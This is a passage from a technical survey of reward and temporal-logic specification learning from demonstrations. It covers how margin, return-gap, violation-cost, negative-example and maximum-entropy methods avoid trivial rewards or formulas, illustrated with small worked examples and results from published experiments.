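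The learned weights in that experiment are mostly sensible. For a driver who avoided other cars, collisions got a weight of −0.077 and the right-hand lane, which this driver preferred, got 0.032. For one who hit as many cars as possible, collisions got 0.234. A third driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so it crashed into the ones in that lane. Collisions got a slightly positive weight for this driver, 0.009, although they were only a side effect of ignoring traffic. The theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights, and the 0.009 is a reason not to read them as the driver's preferences.

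Abbeel and Ng knew the true reward in another experiment, on a 128 × 128 grid. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave a reward to only a few of them. Moves failed 30% of the time. Their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly, and it needed fewer still when they told it which regions had non-zero rewards. This result supports learning through rewards, but it measures the policy's performance, not how well the learned weights match the true ones.

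### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced maximum margin planning in 2006. Their method learns costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, for problems such as planning a robot's route across a map. The cost of any other route must exceed the cost of the demonstrated one by a margin that grows with the difference between them, so a route that differs in one step needs to cost only a little more.

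A loss function, which the designer supplies, measures the difference. According to Fischer's account, the method requires the demonstrated route to cost no more than any other route after subtracting that route's loss. Violations are allowed, but the learner pays for them. For a single demonstration it minimises

[cost of the demonstrated route − min over all routes of (cost − loss)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

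where w contains the weights that determine the costs and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. With several demonstrations, the learner averages the part in square brackets over them.

If w = 0, every route is free. The minimum over routes is then minus the largest loss, so the learner pays the full loss of the worst route. In the two-room example, let the loss be the number of steps a trace spends in room B, so that AAB has a loss of 1 and BBB a loss of 3. Let each step in a room cost c(A) or c(B), and let d = c(B) − c(A). A trace with j steps in B costs jd more than AAA and needs to cost j more, so the shortfall is j(1 − d). The worst trace is BBB when d is below 1, and the objective is

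3 × max(0, 1 − d) + (λ/2)(c(A)² + c(B)²).

The zero cost has a loss of 3. Any other constant cost also has d = 0, so its loss is 3 plus the penalty. With λ = 1, the best costs are −0.5 for room A and 0.5 for room B, which give a loss of only 0.25.

Without the loss, the zero cost would be optimal again, because its objective value would be 0 and the objective can never be negative. With the loss, zero is not optimal even when the penalty is heavy, because the penalty is squared. A squared penalty is negligible for very small weights, so a small step away from zero always lowers the objective. Once λ is above 6, the best difference between the costs is 6/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches 0. If the learner used Ng and Russell's L1 penalty with the same loss, every step away from zero would raise the penalty by λ per unit of difference and lower the rest of the objective by 3. The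 zero cost would then be optimal as soon as λ exceeded 3.

Demonstrations that contradict each other can still produce zero costs. If half the runs read AAA and half read BBB, raising the cost of B lowers the loss on the first half exactly as much as it raises the loss on the second, as long as d stays between −1 and 1. The average loss is 3 throughout that range and higher outside it, so the penalty determines the result and sets both costs to 0. Fischer warns more generally that the method assumes the demonstrator is optimal or close to it, and that when this is false, it often cannot find costs that make the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than all other behaviour.

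### Beating one policy that is known to be worse

A newer approach separates the two tasks. The learner first finds the set of rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal or nearly so, then picks from that set the reward that gives the demonstrator the largest lead over a single baseline policy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this using only recorded runs, without knowing the transition probabilities.

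They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, which gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The policy's average reward is then r · d, the sum of each pair's reward times its share. The learner maximises

r · (d_E − d_base),

where d_E belongs to the demonstrator and d_base to the baseline. If no better baseline is available, they suggest the random policy, because it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. The entries of each occupancy measure add up to 1, so every constant reward scores exactly 0.

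In the endless two-room example, suppose the agent starts in room A. The demonstrator spends all its time there, while the random policy spends 55% of its discounted time in A, including the starting step, and 45% in B. If the reward depends only on the room, the demonstrator's lead over the random policy is 0.45(R(A) − R(B)). With rewards between −1 and 1, the learner chooses 1 for A and −1 for B.

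This second step is needed because the first one cannot exclude the zero reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the demonstrator is close to optimal under any reward in their estimated set, compared with policies that the demonstrations cover well enough. The zero reward has this property with any amount of data, and it belongs to every set they construct. They also warn that setting the error tolerance too low can leave only trivial rewards in the set.

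They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions, where the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in every state. For each number of demonstrations, they ran 200 experiments and compared the optimal behaviour under the learned reward with the optimal behaviour under the true one. The linear program generally came closer to the true optimum than a maximum likelihood method, which fits the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Making the tolerance ten times smaller improved the results, as did adding human comparisons between pairs of runs. Because the best policy takes the same action in every state, the test is useful for studying small differences in reward but gives little evidence about how a learned reward would carry over to a changed environment.

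The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues extends this approach to demonstrators who are all imperfect. Their method chooses the reward that maximises the average demonstrator's lead over the baseline. The constant reward is still a candidate, but it scores 0, which is lower than any reward under which the average demonstrator beats the baseline.

One of their experiments uses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. The demonstrators know only some of the portals and ignore the rest. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to a demonstrator who knows them all. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single different portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, so lower numbers are better. These are averages over 20 random maps:

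| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from one portal to 20 | Return gap | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Grows from one portal to 20 | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Return gap | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because none of those demonstrators comes close to knowing the best routes. The return-gap method combines what they know, while the maximum entropy method hardly improves. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, since every behaviour is optimal under it, so the numbers are only meaningful because the method's objective already excludes constant rewards.

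The language-model experiment with five arithmetic tools gives better evidence that the return-gap method learned something about the task, because a constant reward scores only 0.5 there. The method's score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, averaging 0.702. The maximum entropy baseline did worse than a constant reward.

Kim and colleagues' method needs a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

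### How much the margin itself decides

All these methods can exclude the zero reward, but the reward they return instead depends partly on choices unrelated to the demonstrations. In the three-room example, suppose the baseline is "always go to B". The learner raises R(A) and lowers R(B), but R(C) has no effect on the lead, so a solver may return (1, −1, 1), under which staying in C forever is as good as staying in A. With the random policy as the baseline, the learner would also lower R(C) and return (1, −1, −1). If someone then locks room A, an agent with the first reward will go to C, while an agent with the second will have no preference between B and C. The demonstrations are the same in both cases and contain no information about whether C is better than B.

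Maximising the margin also exaggerates preferences. If the demonstrator values room A at 1 and room B at 0.9, Ng and Russell's program with a small λ still returns 1 and −1. This is harmless when the agent only has to choose between the rooms, because it should go to A either way. But if the learned reward is combined with something else, such as a penalty for walking, the exaggeration can send the agent on a long walk to A that the demonstrator would not have thought worthwhile.

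It also matters whether the learner rewards states or state-action pairs. If the two-room learner can reward state-action pairs, and the rewards must be at least 0 and add up to 1, the demonstrator beats the random policy by the most when the entire reward goes to "going left while in room A". This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. But if someone swaps the doors, going left leads out of room A, so the agent will keep leaving A to collect its reward and then returning. A reward for being in room A would have kept it there.

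The main reply to these objections is that any method that returns a single reward must make such a choice. The feasible set contains many rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, so the method needs some other criterion to pick one. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls Ng and Russell's criteria "natural heuristics", and The Gradient notes that the two researchers expected other criteria to be useful as well.

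The reply is correct, but some choices have better support than others. If people know that the baseline is worse than the demonstrator, that fact about the task rules out every constant reward by itself. But it shows only that the demonstrator's lead is positive, and gives no reason to think that the true reward maximizes the lead. The random policy is a weaker choice of baseline because people usually just assume that it is worse than the demonstrator.

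More information about the task can replace some of these assumptions. Kim and colleagues (2024) also let people compare pairs of runs and state that one is better by at least a fixed amount. No constant reward can satisfy such a comparison when the runs are of equal length. In the three-room example, comparing a run that stays in B with one that stays in C would show which of those rooms the demonstrator prefers, as would a demonstration with room A locked.

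## Formulas that random behaviour would violate

Margin methods choose a reward by how far the demonstrator outscores other policies. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a similar idea to choose a formula. They point out that both demonstrations and random behaviour satisfy the trivial formula G ⊤ ("at every step, true"), so their learner looks for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and random behaviour violates. It subtracts a formula's cost for the random policy from its cost for the demonstrations and prefers formulas with a low result, much as return-gap programs for rewards subtract a baseline policy's score.

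The simplest cost is 0 for a trace that satisfies the formula and 1 for a trace that violates it. A policy's cost is then its probability of violating the formula. In the two-room example, AAA satisfies G A and the random policy violates it with probability 7/8, so G A scores 0 − 7/8 = −7/8. "True" scores 0 − 0 = 0. This cost is enough to exclude "true", but Kasenberg and Scheutz reject it because it treats all violations alike. Under G A, an agent that enters room B once in a thousand steps has the same cost as one that never leaves room B.

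### Violation cost

Their alternative is to count the time steps that would have to be skipped for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula. Let N be a set of time steps, numbered from 0, and let τ∖N be the trace τ without them. The violation cost is

Viol(τ) = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over the steps t in N, among all sets N for which τ∖N satisfies the formula.

Later steps count for less because of the discount factor γ, which also keeps the sum finite on infinite runs.

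In the two-room example without discounting, ABA has a cost of 1 under G A, because skipping the second step leaves AA. BBB has a cost of 3. The random policy spends half of its three steps in room B on average, so its expected cost is 1.5. All four demonstrations are AAA, which has a cost of 0, so the score of G A is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 per demonstration, or −6 in total. With γ = 0.9, the three steps have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the score per demonstration is −1.355.

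Some traces cannot be repaired by skipping. BBB never satisfies F A, whichever steps the learner removes. Kasenberg and Scheutz give such cases the highest possible cost, 1/(1 − γ) on an infinite run, which corresponds to 3 in the undiscounted example. The scores are then:

| Formula | Symbols | Cost of AAA | Expected cost of the random policy | Score per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
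| A | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| F A | 2 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| G B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

"True" scores 0 in every environment and with any number of demonstrations, because no steps have to be skipped for a trace to satisfy it. The same holds for G (A or B) and other trivial formulas that look like rules. If all the demonstrations satisfy a formula, its score is minus the random policy's cost. This score is never above 0, and lower scores are better, so "true" has the worst score that such a formula can have.

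The learner also minimises formula length, the number of symbols in the formula, as a separate objective. It returns the Pareto-efficient formulas, those that no other candidate beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the table these are A, which is shorter, and G A, which has the better score. Both beat "true". Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the final choice to the designer, who has to decide how many extra symbols a better score is worth.

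### Outcomes and intentions

Kasenberg and Scheutz interpret formulas over infinite traces, but demonstrations are finite, so they assume that the demonstrator acts at random after a recording ends. They concede that this is probably wrong, but assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy the formula would make every candidate formula look better than the recording justifies.

The state-based objective uses only the states that the demonstrator visited:

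1. The learner translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the labels of one state at a time and keeps track of what the formula still requires.
2. At each recorded step, the automaton either reads the labels, which is free, or skips them, at a cost of γᵗ.
3. For each state that the automaton could be in, the learner keeps the cheapest sequence of choices leading there.
4. At the end of the recording, it adds the discounted expected cost of acting at random from that point and picks the cheapest total.
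5. It adds up these totals over the m demonstrations and subtracts m times the random policy's cost from the start.

This measures what happened, which may differ from what the demonstrator was trying to do. If someone buys a lottery ticket every week and never wins, the record contains no wins, but the purchases still show that the person wants to win.

The action-based objective uses the demonstrator's choices instead. The learner first finds the interpretation of each run with the lowest violation cost, as above. It then records which actions the demonstrator took in each combination of environment state and automaton state, and builds a policy that picks at random among the recorded actions, or among all available actions where it has no record. The score is this policy's expected violation cost minus that of the random policy. In the two-room example, the policy always goes left, so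 G A again scores −1.5. The two objectives agree in this example because moves never fail.

### The SlimChance experiment

Kasenberg and Scheutz built a domain called SlimChance to separate the two objectives. It has one good state and one bad state. At each step the agent can try, which leads to the good state with probability 0.01, or not try, which always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's task is G good, "at every step, be in the good state". No agent can manage this, so the best policy is to keep trying.

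The demonstrations were three runs of ten steps each. The demonstrator tried to reach the good state every time, but reached it once in one run and never in the other two. The 0/1 cost would not distinguish G good from "true" here. Every policy violates G good with probability 1 over an infinite run, so both formulas would score 0.

They searched for formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidates and keeps the best. Each search ran for 50 generations with 100 formulas, all of the form G φ, and they repeated it 20 times for each objective. The two-symbol formulas that were Pareto efficient in at least two searches were:

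| Objective | Formula | Score | Searches, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | G ⊥ | −0.314 | 18 |
| State-based | G good | −0.314 | 2 |
| Action-based | G good | −0.462 | 20 |

G ⊥ means "at every step, false", and no trace satisfies it. The state-based learner thus avoided "true" but usually returned its opposite. The action-based learner found the correct formula every time. Its reconstructed policy always tries, so it reaches the good state at 1% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the random policy. Over an endless run, this reduces its discounted number of skipped steps by only 0.462, but under G ⊥ the choice of action makes no difference.

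The action-based searches also found longer formulas with better (lower) scores. G (good or X good), "at every step, the good state holds now or next", scored −0.940 and was efficient in five searches. It is a weaker requirement than G good, but its score is about twice as good because each visit to the good state keeps two steps from being skipped, the visit itself and a bad step before it. A lower score therefore does not always mean a stricter or more accurate formula. G good remained in the results because it is shorter.

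### How "false" got in

A learner that requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula can return "true" but never "false". In SlimChance, that requirement would also exclude the correct formula, because every recorded run contains bad states. Kasenberg and Scheutz replace the requirement with a penalty for violations, so the learner can still return a formula that a demonstrator violated through bad luck. However, this change also makes "false" a possible answer again.

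Subtracting the random policy's cost favours "false", because random behaviour violates "false" as badly as possible and so gives it the largest available deduction. Only the demonstrations' own cost can cancel this. In the two-room example it does, and G A wins easily because the demonstrations satisfy it perfectly. In SlimChance the demonstrations violate G good almost as badly as they violate "false", because only one of the 33 recorded states, counting the starting ones, is good.

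By the definitions, the two costs of G ⊥ should still cancel exactly and give it a score of 0, slightly worse than G good. The published score is −0.314 for both formulas, and Kasenberg and Scheutz do not explain the value for G ⊥. Its score is the difference between two large costs, so a small numerical error in either could produce a value like this. The two formulas have the same score and both have two symbols, so the state-based learner had no basis for ranking the correct one higher.

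A designer could exclude "false" by checking that at least one possible trace satisfies each candidate. The check should not depend on how probable such a trace is. In SlimChance, an endless run of good states is possible but has probability 0, so requiring a positive probability would reject G good along with G ⊥.

### A cleaning robot

The second experiment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and five actions. A robot has to clean a room. Each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of battery, and the robot can do nothing more once its battery is empty. The demonstrator's formula was G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Starting with five units of dirt and three of battery, the demonstrator vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again. The environment is deterministic, so all three recordings were identical.

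With both objectives, all 20 searches returned G roomClean and G F roomClean. The second formula requires the room to be clean again and again, forever. The learner never returned the demonstrator's own formula, which has five symbols, because G F roomClean scores better on both objectives with only three. Kasenberg and Scheutz say G roomClean is arguably the better description, because it is shorter and leads to the same behaviour.

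The recordings end with one unit of dirt left, so the room is never clean in them. The learner could still find G roomClean because it has a model of the environment, whereas a learner that accepted only formulas satisfied at every recorded step could not have. When the recordings end, the robot has a charged battery and only that one unit left to clean, so even random actions may clean it. A robot that acts at random from the start is more likely to run out of power first.

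An exact formula search has little protection against tiny errors in the scores. Two of the state-based searches kept G ((G ⊤) U roomClean), which contains the trivial formula. Since G ⊤ always holds, this formula means the same as G F roomClean and should have the same score. The computed scores were −216.91169 and −216.91139, and that difference was enough to make the longer version Pareto efficient.

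The method is also slow. On average, the searches took these times:

| Domain | State-based | Action-based |
|---|---|---|
| SlimChance | about 3 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| CleaningWorld | 5 hours 19 minutes | 9 hours 9 minutes |

Each update of the random policy's cost takes time proportional to the square of the number of states, and the learner must repeat the calculation for every candidate formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach intractable for much larger problems. They add that a reward could express both their tasks, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have been faster.

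### Tasks that need memory

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, kept only the action-based objective and looked for a task that rewards could not express. In their task, a care robot should help a person if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. The signals come at random moments, and the current state does not include the most recent one. The researchers gave Ng and Russell's algorithm 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated the test 500 times. In every trial, the resulting policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps.

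The designer could add the last signal to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knew which parts of the past mattered would already almost know the rule. This is a good argument for specifying tasks with formulas, but the experiment does not test whether their learner can find the correct formula. It has 15 symbols, and they acknowledge that finding it would take a long time.

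Another task for the formula learner had a demonstrator that maximised randomly generated rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following a learned formula earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The formula "true" would have given that agent no guidance, so this result is better evidence that the learned formulas carried information about the task.

### Labelled negative examples

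A random policy is only a substitute for examples of bad behaviour, because it sometimes performs the task correctly by accident. The learner therefore cannot treat every random run as a negative example. In the two-room example, one random run in eight is AAA, the same as the demonstrations. If someone labels even one trace as negative, that rules out "true", just as one positive example rules out "false".

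*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) describes a learner that finds the smallest formula consistent with both the positive and the negative examples. Starting from size 1, it expresses the search for a consistent formula of that size as a problem in ordinary Boolean logic and passes it to a solver, increasing the size until the solver finds a solution. Without the preference for small formulas, the learner could just list the differences between each positive and each negative example, which would be easy but unhelpful.

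Which trace receives the negative label matters a great deal. Suppose the learner has the four runs of AAA:

- If BBB is negative, "true" is gone, but A still fits and is the shortest answer.
- If AAB is negative, A and F A are gone as well, because AAB satisfies both. The shortest formula left is G A.

AAB is more informative because it differs from the demonstrations only at the last step. A person who wants to teach "stay in room A" should therefore show a run that almost succeeds.

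Neider and Gavran also allow the set of negative examples to be empty, which brings back the old problem in a different form. Their language has no symbol for "true", which they write as "p or not p", so a single label is a shorter formula. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, give the example of a program in which two processes share a resource. From one positive trace, Neider and Gavran's tool may return the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". Every trace of this program starts that way, so the formula is as uninformative as "true", and adding more positive traces need not change the result. Comparison with random behaviour would show that the formula is uninformative, since random runs of the program satisfy it too.

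Even with negative examples, the learner may return a formula that fits the traces but isn't what the developer intended. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot's positive trace goes from region A to region B and stays there, while the negative one gets stuck in a dangerous region R. A learner may return a formula requiring the robot to start in A and then remain in B, although the developer only wanted to keep it from getting stuck in R. Their tool, ATLAS, lets users restrict the form of the answer. For the two processes, they asked for a rule that must hold at every step and that mentions the critical sections, the parts of the program that use the shared resource. ATLAS returned the rule that the two processes may never be in their critical sections at the same time. The user supplied much of that answer, but someone who knows what kind of rule to look for may find this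 easier than choosing the right traces.

Most later learners use the same inputs. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) notes in its related-work section that most methods for inferring temporal formulas need both positive and negative examples. Much of the progress since then has been in speed. Bolt, a 2025 tool by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates small formulas and then combines them with "and" and "or". It was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were at least as short in 98% of cases.

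If nobody has collected negative examples, a learner can ask for them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It picks two, generates a trace that only one of them accepts, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. To choose between "true" and F A in the two-room example, the learner would have to ask about BBB, the only trace on which they differ. The teacher only has to judge a description of a run, so nobody has to carry out a dangerous run to produce a negative example.

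Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. When the learner compared all remaining candidates, it identified every target. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed 6.2 more questions on average when it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 when it could ask only about traces possible in a given environment. These results depend on the teacher never making a mistake and the learner knowing the size of the target formula to within one symbol.

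The limit on size matters because labels alone often cannot determine the formula. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) proves that, for most fragments of linear temporal logic, some formulas cannot be singled out by any finite set of labelled finite traces. For example, "p holds at some step" and "p holds within the first n steps" agree on every trace of at most n steps, so they agree on all of a teacher's examples if n is at least the length of the longest one. Negative examples can therefore eliminate "true" immediately and still leave infinitely many other formulas. In the two-room example, every run has three steps, so labels for all eight traces would determine which behaviour the task allows.

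## Maximum entropy inference of rewards and of formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz subtract the cost of random behaviour from the cost of the demonstrations. Maximum entropy methods also compare demonstrations with random behaviour, but through probabilities. They model a demonstrator who usually, but not always, chooses what scores higher, and calculate how probable the demonstrations are under each candidate reward or formula. The zero reward gives this demonstrator no reason to prefer any action, so it predicts random behaviour, and demonstrations can be evidence against it.

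### A probability for every trace

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for behaviour with the same feature totals as the demonstrations, but many different policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a way to choose in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Among the probability distributions over traces that match the demonstrations' totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), summed over all traces τ. It is 0 when one trace is certain and highest when all traces are equally probable. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy means assuming nothing about the demonstrator beyond the totals.

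Suppose moves never fail, and let f(τ) be the list of feature totals for trace τ. The derivation has three steps:

1. Maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average of f(τ) equals its average over the demonstrations.
2. Attach a multiplier μ to the first constraint and a list of multipliers w to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −ln P(τ) − 1 + μ + w · f(τ) = 0.
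3. Solve for P(τ). The result is P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all traces.

The product w · f(τ) is the return of the trace τ under a reward with weights w, so a trace's probability grows exponentially with its return. A trace whose return is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

When w is zero, every exponential is 1 and all traces are equally probable. In the two-room example, each of the eight traces has probability 1/8, as under the random policy. Other constant rewards give the same probabilities, because adding c to the reward at each of T steps multiplies both Z and every exponential by e^(cT).

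"All traces equally probable" matches the random policy only if every state offers the same number of actions. Hussain's *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides on the 2008 paper, gives an example with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same move. The maximum entropy model gives that move a probability of 2/3, while a policy that chooses at random between the two possible first moves gives it 1/2. In the examples below, every state has the same number of actions, so the maximum entropy model and the random policy agree.

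### Why demonstrations move the learner away from zero

The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For m demonstrations τ₁, …, τₘ, the log likelihood is

L(w) = Σ w · f(τᵢ) − m ln Z(w),

and its gradient is

Σ f(τᵢ) − m × (average of f under the model).

The gradient of L is the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and those the model predicts. At w = 0, the model predicts random behaviour. If the demonstrator's totals differ from random ones, the gradient at zero is not zero, and some other reward makes the demonstrations more probable. Since L is concave, zero is the best answer only if the totals match exactly.

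In the two-room example, let the features count the steps in each room, and let d = R(A) − R(B). Each step is then an independent choice in which the agent goes left with probability e^d/(1 + e^d). The four demonstrations contain twelve steps. If one of them is changed to B, the best fit has e^d/(1 + e^d) = 11/12, which gives d = ln 11, or about 2.40. Other numbers of steps in B give these results:

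| Steps in B, out of 12 | Fitted value of R(A) − R(B) | Probability of the demonstrations, relative to the zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 4,096 times |
| 1 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 | 131 times |
| 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 4.8 times |
| 6 | 0 | the same |

Ng and Russell's program exaggerates weak preferences, but here the size of the fitted difference depends on how often the demonstrator slips.

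In the first row, the demonstrator always chooses room A. This looks like an unlimited preference for that room, so the likelihood keeps rising as d grows and no finite reward is best. Penalizing large rewards fixes this, but the form of the penalty matters, as it did for margins. With the squared penalty from maximum margin planning and a weight of 1, the fitted difference is about 2.26. An absolute-value penalty also gives a finite answer, but it returns the zero reward once its weight reaches 6, the size of the gradient at zero for each room.

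The model can also fail to distinguish a demonstrator who has a preference from a random one. With two runs of AAA and two of BBB, the fitted difference is 0, as it was in maximum margin planning, because the features do not record the demonstrator's plain preference for staying in one place. If the designer added a feature that counts changes of room, the demonstrations would score 0 on it, random behaviour would average 1 per run, and the learner would find a non-zero reward.

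The learner can also return a non-zero reward for a demonstrator who acts at random. A demonstrator who tosses a coin at each of twelve steps visits each room exactly six times with probability 924/4,096, or about 23%. Otherwise the learned reward is non-zero, though it is usually small and shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows.

Duplicate actions can bring back the zero reward in Ng and Russell's program, but they affect this model differently. If the agent can also "go left slowly", random behaviour enters room A two times out of three. To explain 11 steps out of 12 in room A, the learner then needs 2e^d = 11, so d falls to ln 5.5, or about 1.70. The reward is still not zero, but it now depends on how the designer lists the actions.

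Hussain summarises the driving experiment in the 2008 paper. Ziebart and colleagues used location data from 100,000 miles of driving around Pittsburgh, divided it into about 13,000 trips, and described each stretch of road by 22 features such as its speed and number of lanes. The routes that each method predicted matched the drivers' real routes as follows:

| Method | Average match | Trips with a match above 90% |
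|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model is the best of the three, but the travel-time rule, which learns nothing about drivers' preferences, is only about six points behind on average. The comparison tests route predictions, so it is only indirect evidence that the weights describe what drivers want.

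Matching the demonstrator's totals also means matching their habitual mistakes. Rare slips in random directions weaken the fitted preference slightly, but the inference treats a mistake that everyone makes as a preference.

### When moves can fail

In an environment with chance, the simplest extension of maximum entropy inference weights each trace by the exponential of its reward times the probability of its chance events. This makes the predicted agent too optimistic. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, explain that this happens because the model lets the agent's choices depend on outcomes the agent has not yet seen.

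Suppose a safe door gives a reward of 1, while a risky door gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The simple extension assigns the safe door a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the risky door a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 6.36. It therefore predicts the agent will take the risky door 70% of the time, even though that door's average reward is only 0.4. The rare large reward dominates because the model exponentiates rewards before averaging them.

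Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), replace ordinary entropy with causal entropy. This adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that point. The policy with the highest causal entropy follows from three equations, which the learner solves backwards from the end of the run:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

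V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These would be the ordinary equations for an optimal policy if V(s) were the largest Q-value instead of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The risky door now has a Q-value of 0.4 and the other door has a Q-value of 1, so the predicted probability of taking the risky door falls to 35%.

If the reward is zero and every state has the same number of actions, all actions in a state have the same Q-value, so the policy is again uniformly random. The same holds for potential-based trivial rewards. In a model with causal entropy, all the rewards that make every policy optimal without the entropy term therefore give the same random policy.

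### Other ways to make the optimal policy unique

The three equations also describe an agent that maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the entropy term. Their agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − Ω(π(· | s)),

where Ω is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities, called a regulariser. Negative entropy is one example. Their aim is to exclude constant rewards, and they build on a 2019 proof by Geist and colleagues that an agent with such a regulariser has exactly one optimal policy.

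Let J(r, π) be the total that policy π achieves under reward r, including the regulariser, and let π_E be the demonstrator's policy. The learner chooses r to maximise

J(r, π_E) − max over π of J(r, π).

This difference is never positive. Without Ω, a constant reward makes it 0, its maximum, for every demonstrator. With Ω, a constant reward makes it negative unless the demonstrator follows the policy with the smallest Ω. In the two-room example with one slip, the demonstrator's entropy is 0.287 per step and that of a coin toss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so under a constant reward the demonstrator falls short by 0.406 per step. The shortfall over twelve steps is 4.88, the logarithm of the 131 in the earlier table.

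Jeon and colleagues give a reward that solves the problem for any such regulariser and requires only Ω and its gradient. For ordinary entropy, this reward is ln π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. If the demonstrator slips one time in twelve, the reward is ln(11/12) for going left and ln(1/12) for going right, and the difference is again ln 11.

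Using Tsallis entropy as the regulariser gives a finite reward difference even when the demonstrator never slips. In its simplest form, this entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. The formula then makes the difference in reward between two actions twice the difference in their probabilities. With one slip in twelve this is 2 × (11/12 − 1/12) ≈ 1.67, and with no slips it is 2. A larger difference would fit the perfect demonstrator equally well, since an agent with this regulariser never goes right once the difference reaches 2. The choice of regulariser therefore affects the size of the learned reward, and we cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which regulariser is correct.

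### What remains ambiguous

Excluding the trivial rewards does not leave a single answer. Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that produce a given policy π when the agent maximises its reward plus λ times its entropy. They are

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is then the agent's value function under it. The last two terms are a potential-based reward, so adding a potential or a constant changes nothing that an observer in this environment could see.

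Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, and n numbers remain free.

In the endless two-room example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the demonstrator goes left with probability 11/12 in both rooms. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| Move | Reward when v is 0 everywhere | Reward when v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 0 |
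|---|---|---|
| stay in A | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| go from A to B | −2.48 | 7.52 |
| go from B to A | −0.09 | −9.09 |
| stay in B | −2.48 | −2.48 |

Both make the agent go left 11 times out of 12, although the second column pays best for leaving room A.

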